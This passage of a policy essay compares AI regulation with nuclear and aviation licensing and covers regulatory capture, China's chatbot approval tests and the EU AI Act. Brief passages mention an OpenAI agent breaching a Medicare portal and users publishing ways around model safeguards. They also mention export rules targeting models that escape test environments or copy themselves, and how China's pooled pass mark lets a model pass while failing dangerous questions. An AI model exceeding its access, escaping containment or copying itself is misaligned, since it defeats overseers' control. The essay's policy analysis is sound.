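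| | Each start-up | The giant |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the rule | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of compliance | $5 million | $5 million |
| Profit from the start-ups' former customers | None | $40 million |
| Result | Loss of $3 million | Profit of $2.035 billion |

The giant gains $35 million from the rule, so it could sensibly spend several million dollars lobbying for it. Suppose ten million customers each lose $10 a year because the product they preferred has gone. Together they lose $100 million, almost three times the giant's gain, but no customer would hire a lobbyist to save $10.

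A legislature can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies. If the rule in the example exempts companies with revenue below $50 million, the start-ups survive and the giant still pays its $5 million. A threshold based on computing, as *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests, has a similar effect. A start-up that wants to compete at the frontier must still pay the full cost once it crosses the threshold, but another $5 million is a much smaller obstacle for a company spending $100 million on training. Whether a company supports such exemptions or lobbies against them is therefore a good test of its motives.

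### What researchers have counted

To record how AI companies influence regulation in practice, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' existing collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

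The numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Moves between government and company jobs appeared in 24% and 5%. There were ten such cases in all, six of them in the United States. A low figure doesn't prove that lobbying is rare, since much of it happens in private.

The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on.

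A broader problem is that the study defines capture too loosely. Its list includes breaking or misreading copyright, privacy and labour laws, which may be serious misconduct but can happen without a compliant regulator. It also includes attempts to shape public opinion, some of which are ordinary political argument. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their study is most useful as a catalogue of tactics.

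Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a narrower idea, that companies win by giving regulators more technical information than anyone else. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, businesses' comments contained less evidence than others. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law.

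This is evidence against capture through public comments alone, but we can infer little from it about private meetings, and supplying evidence does not necessarily bring influence. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

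### When companies want a rule, and when they want none

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is bad. In the dilemma zone of the race that Han and colleagues modelled, a safety rule raises each developer's payoff from 30 to 50 per round. Both developers would have a selfish reason to ask for the rule, which would also protect everyone else. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies capture, argues that a rule can match one group's wishes without being the result of capture. A critic also has to show that the public would be better off with a different rule, or with none.

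Almost everyone in this debate has an interest in its outcome, so guessing at motives doesn't settle it. Howard noted that many of the people behind *Frontier AI Regulation* had connections to OpenAI and Google. But Google also funds Brookings, which published the case against licences, as do Microsoft and Meta. Meta gave its models away and had reason to dislike a licence. Brookings says its donors did not influence the article. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, adds that some of the big companies' challengers wanted the government to intervene too.

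Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, whose main worry was that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. The articles that Birhane and colleagues collected fit this worry better than the idea that companies seek licences, since the most common arguments in them were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape. By 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of a political fund that promised tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

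The accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, describes companies that denounce a proposed rule as capture because they want no rule at all. The accusation needs the same scrutiny as the rule. Anyone who makes it should be able to name the provision that shuts out competitors and say how to change it.

Companies that cannot stop a rule may still try to weaken it, and a weak rule can be worse than none. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular field. A well-designed safety requirement can make the technology safer and leave both companies better off, but a badly designed one can lower safety overall, because the builder does less safety work and relies on what the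 adapter is legally required to do. A developer that persuades legislators to put the duty on its customers could therefore leave the public less safe than it would be without the law.

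## What licensing did to nuclear power and aviation

Congress did not act on Altman's request for a licensing agency, so both sides of that argument had to rely on predictions. Reactors and airliners have needed government approval for decades, so their history is better evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars study the American regulators of both industries as possible blueprints for AI regulation and are generally optimistic about adapting them. But American companies almost stopped building new reactors after 1978, while air travel grew more than tenfold and became much safer.

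### How a reactor gets its licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by five commissioners, decides whether a company may build and run a reactor in the United States. Under the older procedure, the company first applies for a permit to build and later for a licence to operate. A newer procedure combines the two steps, as the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains. In either case, NRC staff examine the design and the site, a committee of experts advises the NRC, and the applicant pays for the staff's time by the hour. State governments and local residents can object at a hearing and challenge the decision in court.

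Many people can delay a nuclear plant, and when it needs one licence to build and another to operate, they can do so after the company has spent its money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished at a cost of about $6 billion, but the county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation, and it never sold commercial power.

Reviews of nuclear construction permits became much longer around 1970. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found that permits issued before July 1971 took 14 months on average. That month, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the regulator had to assess each plant's environmental effects itself. Applications pending at the time took 40 months on average, and later ones took 33. But reviews were already lengthening in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't explain the whole increase.

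Benson also describes a 1979 study by Linda Cohen of opponents' objections at hearings. Opponents' legal manoeuvres mostly failed, and officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet hearings with objections about accidents took 11 months longer on average. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the regulator's own doubts about reactor safety.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

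The widest comparison of nuclear construction costs is a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those built, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of them worked. The study uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest.

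Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses the study's figures to show that American plants cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s (in 2010 dollars) and up to nearly $11,000 if finished after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plants half built at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

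New safety rules seem to explain only part of the high cost of building nuclear plants. The regulator had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Many of the new requirements applied to plants already under construction, so workers sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1980 study found that construction workers lost almost 6 hours a week to redoing work and another 11 to missing materials or tools, a delay that is harder to attribute to the regulator.

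Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these causes in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They first divided the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and compared them between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. Some of that spending went on satisfying inspectors, but the accounts don't show how much.

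Eash-Gates and colleagues then modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in after an accident. Its cost depends on the volume and price of each material, and on the wages of the workers and how much they install per hour. The researchers calculated how much each of these raised the cost between 1976 and 2017, and used patents, papers and worker surveys to assign the changes to broader causes. About 30% of the increase came from safety staff and inspections interrupting work on the site. Another 30% came from research and development, including a redesign that made the steel shell five times as thick. Most of the rest came from worsening performance, due to problems such as late materials and low morale.

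IFP cites the 30% as the minimum share of rising whole-plant costs that regulation caused. The figure can't support that, because the containment building's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's total. Regulation's share of the whole increase could well be higher, since safety was also one aim of the redesign, but Eash-Gates and colleagues did not measure it. An older study that IFP cites blamed regulation for a 176% rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. It is safe to say that safety rules were a major cause, but the estimates are too far apart to give a percentage.

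Delay was expensive even when nobody had to rebuild anything. Suppose a company spends $6 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 8% interest. Interest brings the total to about $7.7 billion if construction takes six years and about $10.1 billion if it takes twelve.

Orders also dried up because forecasts of electricity demand fell in the 1970s and interest rates rose. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) points out that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

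The longer reviews may have made reactors somewhat safer. Benson found that reactors whose operating licences took 1% longer later reported about 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents a month. If that held over larger differences, a reactor whose review took twice as long would report about a quarter fewer incidents. Benson controlled for the reactor's age and technology, among other things, but warns that the data can't prove the reviews caused the improvement. Minor incidents are also an uncertain guide to the risk of a meltdown.

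### Countries that kept costs down

The other countries in Lovering's data avoided an increase as steep as America's. Pielke gives these overnight costs per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars:

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (most begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
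| South Korea | About $3,500 (begun in 1972) | $1,762–2,061 (begun from 2008 to 2013) |

China's nuclear costs halved by the early 2000s and have been fairly stable since, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). Reactors there usually take five or six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones. Liu and colleagues give much of the credit to stable regulation, cheap state loans and domestic suppliers, some of whose parts cost half as much as imports.

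Koomey and colleagues distrust the South Korean figures, which come from the national utility and have had no independent audit. They also argue that leaving out interest hides the cost of delays, and that costs rose in almost every other country in the sample. South Korea also had a safety problem. In 2012, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for reactor parts. Even so, the American cost increase was much larger than most, and countries with the same basic technology avoided one that large.

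South Korea and China repeatedly built similar reactors, and France did so within each generation of its design. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that standard designs were a by-product of state ownership, because a central authority ran both the nuclear industry and the electricity system. These countries avoided stagnation by accepting a monopoly. The United States had several reactor designers and dozens of utilities, and it changed the rules for all of them during construction. The lesson for AI is to keep rules steady during a project, which doesn't require a single national developer.

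### The official who is blamed only for accidents

Until 2024 the NRC's legal mission was public health and safety, and it had no duty to consider the harm done by refusing or delaying a reactor. That harm can be large if coal supplies the power instead. Our World in Data estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, against 0.03 for nuclear power. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that much power from coal would kill almost 200 people a year, though the coal figure comes from older European plants and cleaner ones would kill fewer. Nobody can identify these victims, so the official who delayed the reactor won't be called to account for their deaths, but an official who approves a reactor that melts down will be blamed. Officials therefore have a reason to ask for another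 study even when it doesn't make the public safer.

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had the opposite problem. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and activists accused it of hiding its own engineers' doubts about emergency cooling. Congress abolished it, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975.

Congress has since partly reversed course. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 added efficiency to the NRC's mission, the first expansion beyond health and safety since the agency's creation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026). The agency must now avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy.

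President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, published in the Federal Register. According to the order, the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order requires a decision on a new reactor within 18 months and caps the fees the NRC can collect, so a slow review no longer earns the agency more money. It also directs the NRC to set strict limits on when it can demand design changes during construction, which is the instruction the cost studies support best.

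The cost studies offer less support for another change, the NRC's plan to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on its fixed limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the principle to a rule that people must drive as slowly as they reasonably can, whatever the speed limit, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that companies would lose their incentive to keep doses well below the limit. Nieh is right that a vague standard gives officials a lot of discretion, but none of the cost studies isolates what this one added to the price of a reactor.

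Reviews are already faster. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming after a technical review of less than 18 months, as Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports. In September the NRC approved a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after 14 months, the average before Calvert Cliffs. The TerraPower review began before Congress passed the ADVANCE Act and used the old two-step procedure, so the agency could evidently work faster without new rules. It is too early to say whether construction will be cheaper. TerraPower doesn't expect to finish until 2031, and will then need an operating licence.

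A November 2026 rule sets deadlines for contested hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. The agency must meet them with fewer experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports. If the agency lacks the competent staff to finish a review in time, it must either refuse good reactors or approve ones it has not properly checked.

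### How flying became safer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner in stages, with a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The FAA publishes its standards in advance. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a chance of less than one in a billion per hour of flight.

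Aviation regulation combines certification with accident investigation and incident reporting. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress made fully independent in 1974, investigates accidents. It can't write rules or impose fines, but it can criticise the FAA, which would find it awkward to investigate its own approvals. Airlines must notify the board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

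Flying has become far safer over the same decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, about a 39-fold improvement. Meanwhile, the number of airline passengers grew from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019.

The figures show that an industry can grow quickly under strict approval, but not how many lives certification saved, because better engines, radar and flight simulators deserve much of the credit for safer flying. Aviation also had an advantage over nuclear power, because most victims of a crash are the airline's own customers. Airlines and manufacturers lose business when people are afraid to fly, so they have their own reasons to want strict rules. The industry still became concentrated, and Boeing and Airbus now make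 most of the world's large airliners.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, the 12th new version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes how the FAA amended the existing type certificate. The review could therefore concentrate on what had changed. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, 189 in the first and 157 in the second, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

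Both crashes involved software called MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier versions and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS automatically pushed it down again. But it relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA has long let manufacturers' engineers check designs on its behalf, because it can't afford to employ specialists in every part of an aircraft. These engineers represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had felt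 undue pressure.

The committee's investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and react within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing was also in a hurry because Airbus had a more efficient rival on the market. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down how new MCAS was.

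The FAA also failed in ways that had little to do with delegation. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on the third day. Airlines in other countries were better protected because their own regulators could disagree with the FAA.

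The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. A panel appointed by the Department of Transportation took a different view of delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the system was effective and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The first conclusion is plausible for most of the work, since the same system had approved many safe aircraft. But engineers who check their employer's work can't report what the employer hides from them, and may hesitate to report what they do find.

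Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act for it, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. It must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating work on a critical system. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot. The act also protects their employees who report problems.

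The act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need modern cockpit alerts. In December 2022 Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that were going to miss the deadline, in exchange for other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA then limited Boeing's production. In September 2025 the agency again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates, a power it had taken away after the crashes. Regulators find delegation hard to give up, and plans to let private auditors judge AI developers face the same problem, especially if the developers choose and pay the auditors.

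### What doesn't carry over to AI

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes FAA certification as a way to control the training of an AI model, the release of its parameters and the sale of access to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for aviation-style testing. Such plans have to cope with how quickly AI changes. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, which was only a revision of an old design, and even the NRC's 14-month review is longer than most models stay at the frontier. Developers also change models after release, and the MAX shows how much can go wrong when reviewers treat a large change as a small one.

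Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because they knew where the aircraft were. There were 387 of them, and each needed an airport. If an AI model runs only on its company's own computers, the company can withdraw it even faster, and can repair it for every customer at once. But nobody can withdraw a model if its parameters are public or thieves have copied them.

The hardest problem is testing whether a system is safe enough. Aircraft manufacturers don't prove through test flights that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the failure rates of individual parts and combine them. For software, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains, they follow DO-178, a standard that requires them to trace every step of development. The paper takes aviation as evidence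 that measurable safety thresholds are possible for complex systems, but concedes that engineers can't check a neural network against defined requirements the way they check conventional software, because the network's behaviour comes from training. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that aviation specialists accept that their existing methods fail for AI systems. It suggests applying aviation's standards to the documents that specify how an AI should behave, which might make the rules clearer but would not show that the model follows them.

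A general-purpose model also has millions of users, some of whom will look for ways around its safeguards, whereas airline passengers rarely try to make the plane crash. A test that was adequate on the day of release may be inadequate a week later, when somebody publishes a new way to get past the safeguards.

Accident reporting and independent investigation would be easier to copy, because neither requires an agreed test of safety. An airline must report a crash immediately, but apparently no rule required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Investigators would need the legal power to demand records, because the logs of an AI agent's actions are usually on the developer's computers. They would also need to be independent of the agency that approved the model.

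## China: approval before release, joined to censorship

China's system for approving chatbots is much less open than American regulation of reactors and airliners, where regulators publish their standards and people can challenge their decisions in court. The agency in charge, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also censors the internet. It approves chatbots under rules called the Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023. By the end of October 2026 the CAC had accepted 1,245 generative AI services, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications built on approved models. These figures count services and applications, not models or companies.

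### Who needs approval

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which could describe almost any public chatbot.

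A company must normally file a model with the CAC if it trains the model itself or runs somebody else's unfiled open model on its own servers. If its app only calls a model that has already been approved, it has to register the app with the local office instead. A company whose staff use a chatbot internally usually needs to do neither. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), which sets out these categories, adds that no published rule specifies how much retraining turns a registered app into a model that needs its own filing. Start-ups can therefore enter the market without filing a model, but only as customers of a company that already has approval.

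### From filing to permission

For earlier kinds of software, "filing" meant little more than paperwork. Rules from 2022 required the owner of a recommendation algorithm to file within ten working days of launching it. The Interim Measures use nearly the same wording, but *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, found that officials had added a second, much harder procedure for public generative AI.

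The company first tests its own model. It submits the results with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions, its user agreement and its instructions for the people who label its training data. It creates accounts through which officials, or possibly contractors, can question the model before release. If the testers dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they question it again. The local office passes the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. The lawyers gave conflicting accounts of whether every local office runs its own tests.

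Angela Huyue Zhang described this system as registration, while Matt Sheehan thought it closer to licensing because officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' statements to Bit Wise support Sheehan's view. The law requires a filing, but officials have come to treat it as an application for permission.

The CAC publishes the services it accepts but not those it rejects. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and apply again, though some may keep reapplying for a long time. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision and no appeal procedure. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a missing product was dangerous, politically awkward or never submitted. In May 2024 the news site 36kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may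 never have wanted to release them.

Officials in Beijing have since cut the average approval time from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Nationally, the CAC accepted 446 services in 2025, bringing the total to 748, as MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports. It accepted 497 more in the first ten months of 2026.

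### What the tests measure

A national standard in force since November 2025 describes the tests a company should run. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these minimum requirements:

| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Questions it must try | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
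| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

People check one sample of answers for harmful content, and software checks another. The company must also test its training data and discard any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy".

Most of the 31 risks would be familiar to regulators anywhere. They include breaches of privacy and copyright, defamation, obscenity, unreliable medical information and nine kinds of discrimination. Three are political: inciting subversion of the socialist system, harming the national interest or image, and undermining national unity or social stability. Officials can also apply two others, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, to political content whenever they want.

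Politics seems to matter more in practice than it does on this list. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse. About half of the latter concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to the extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. There is no official account of what the CAC's own testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to concentrate on content.

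A company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions, because the model must answer some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". An answer that harms the national image would count against the model in the first test, so the safest response is the official one. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes the likely result. In its experiment, researchers put the same questions in Chinese to three Chinese chatbots, from accounts set to New York. When a question touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule or on the current leaders, the chatbots repeated government rhetoric word for word.

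The standard is much weaker on the dangers that worry advocates of frontier regulation. The 31 risks it lists don't include cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control, though an official could stretch "endangering national security" to cover them. A clause in an earlier version, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the final standard's requirements omit the clause.

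The pass mark would also work badly for such dangers because it pools all the risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on one type of risk, which is the minimum for the political and discriminatory types. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and answered everything else properly would score 97.5% and pass easily. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude remarks about people's occupations, but not if even one is a usable recipe for a germ that could cause a pandemic.

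### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, as Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* ("Key developments in China's AI governance in 2025") explains. The labels help people recognise deepfakes. They also help the authorities trace and punish whoever spreads material they dislike, according to a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

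China's new incident-reporting rules also mix safety with politics. They give most companies four hours to report a serious network incident to their provincial regulator, whereas OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. A companion guide for generative AI puts grave violations of "core socialist values" in the same class as large data leaks.

In October 2025 legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. The article promises support for the technology and calls for attention to ethics, risk monitoring and risk assessment, but it is too general to stop any particular model. A comprehensive AI law is still in preparation. The state planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up the work, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

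Rules for humanlike companions had a more immediate effect. They came into force on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality for sustained emotional interaction. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's main chatbots, switched off the feature that let users create their own characters, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Users also lost access to old conversations. Doubao cited only "product adjustments", but the timing suggests that both companies found it easier to withdraw the feature than to make it comply.

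The government's most specific rules on frontier models concern exports. In October 2026 two ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending certain models abroad, including any with at least two trillion parameters or trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The proposal would ban the export of AI that is good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Officials can evidently describe these abilities in a rule, but the proposal would not require anyone to test for them before releasing a model in China.

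### Does approval lead to political control?

A power to approve models can easily be used for censorship. Officials can make a company retrain a chatbot before release, and a company that wants to launch soon has little reason to argue. Every user then gets the approved version, and the public never sees the answers officials objected to, whereas readers may notice when officials delete a post.

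But the Chinese government censored the internet long before it reviewed chatbots, and it still does much of its censorship after release. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report of December 2025, the authorities said they had removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content they considered illegal or harmful during three months of an enforcement campaign. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Mondaq. Some had not filed, and others had broken different rules. Chinese chatbots would probably still avoid criticising the Party if the CAC lost its power of prior approval.

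China is good evidence of what a government that already controls speech can do with model approval, but weaker evidence that approval would turn another government into a censor. Any country's approval system could still have the features that make abuse easy, such as unpublished tests, unexplained refusals and the lack of a deadline.

The content controls also have some benefits. Foreign researchers told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese chatbots were often safer than American ones by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering users towards self-harm.

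The approval rules have done less for security. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported on inspections of services that had already filed or registered. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Attackers could get round some models' protections and obtain personal information or internal passwords. The bureau warned that filing is a condition of entry and does not prove safety. It also complained that most operators focus on making models say fewer wrong things, which is predictable when the test mostly measures what models say.

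### Why the industry kept moving

Requiring approval has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing strong models, many of which anyone can download. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap with American leaders in 2026. There are at least three possible reasons.

The exemptions probably matter most to frontier developers. A company can train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad without filing it, because the Interim Measures apply only when it serves the public in mainland China. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas while they waited for approval at home. Foreign sales also account for much of the growth. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that text chatbots and general assistants earn little in China, and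 that Chinese laboratories depend increasingly on foreign demand. A two-month wait to release such products at home therefore loses little revenue. The exemption for business customers is less certain, since officials have sometimes asked for filings for products meant only for companies.

The proposed export controls could narrow the foreign exemption, but so far they look mild. They would not restrict companies that give foreigners access to a model over the internet. State media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had completed the procedures for overseas use within a week of the announcement.

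The tests also seem fairly easy to pass, which helps to explain how more than a thousand services got through. Companies write their own questions within the standard's categories and can try again after failing. Woo's *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* reports that specialised agencies help them prepare. Under the standard, a company only has to carry out a new assessment itself after an important update. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu helped draft the standard, along with universities and state institutes. The companies had the expertise, but they also had a reason to prefer a test they could pass. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

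Official support also gives reviewers a motive to help applicants through. Beijing's city government presented its number of approved models, the highest of any Chinese city, as an achievement. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Asia Society reports that the state is expected to underwrite its long-term success. People familiar with the Chinese government's thinking told the *Wall Street Journal* that it feared falling behind the United States if it regulated too much. But reviewers can get applicants through in two months only because companies can pass the test by retraining their models.

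Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributed, and the CAC's list omits products that companies abandoned or never attempted. Still, China's experience makes it hard to argue that any approval requirement must cripple an AI industry. It is a much poorer guide to the burden of the stricter licences that *Frontier AI Regulation* considered in 2023, which might have covered a model's development as well as its release. China requires no approval for development, and its reviewers mostly ask for something companies already know how to produce, a chatbot that avoids certain subjects. Evidence that a model can't help to build a weapon would take longer to produce, and some models might fail however much companies retrained them.

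## The EU AI Act: detailed rules, their cost and their postponement

The European Union (EU) lets companies release even frontier models without prior approval, whereas China requires officials to approve public chatbots before release. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed duties in advance and lets officials investigate and fine companies and withdraw products afterwards. Its most demanding rules on how people use AI were due to take effect in August 2026, but legislators postponed them six days beforehand.

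### Rules for uses

The older part of the Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, classifies AI systems by how they are used. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and, with some exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work.

High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Some are stand-alone programs used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are safety components of products such as lifts and toys. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, keep documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It must then assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Most providers of stand-alone systems can do this themselves, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A provider can also conclude that a system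 in one of these sensitive fields poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system.

Systems with limited risk mainly have to be open about what they are. Chatbots must identify themselves as machines, and deepfakes need a label.

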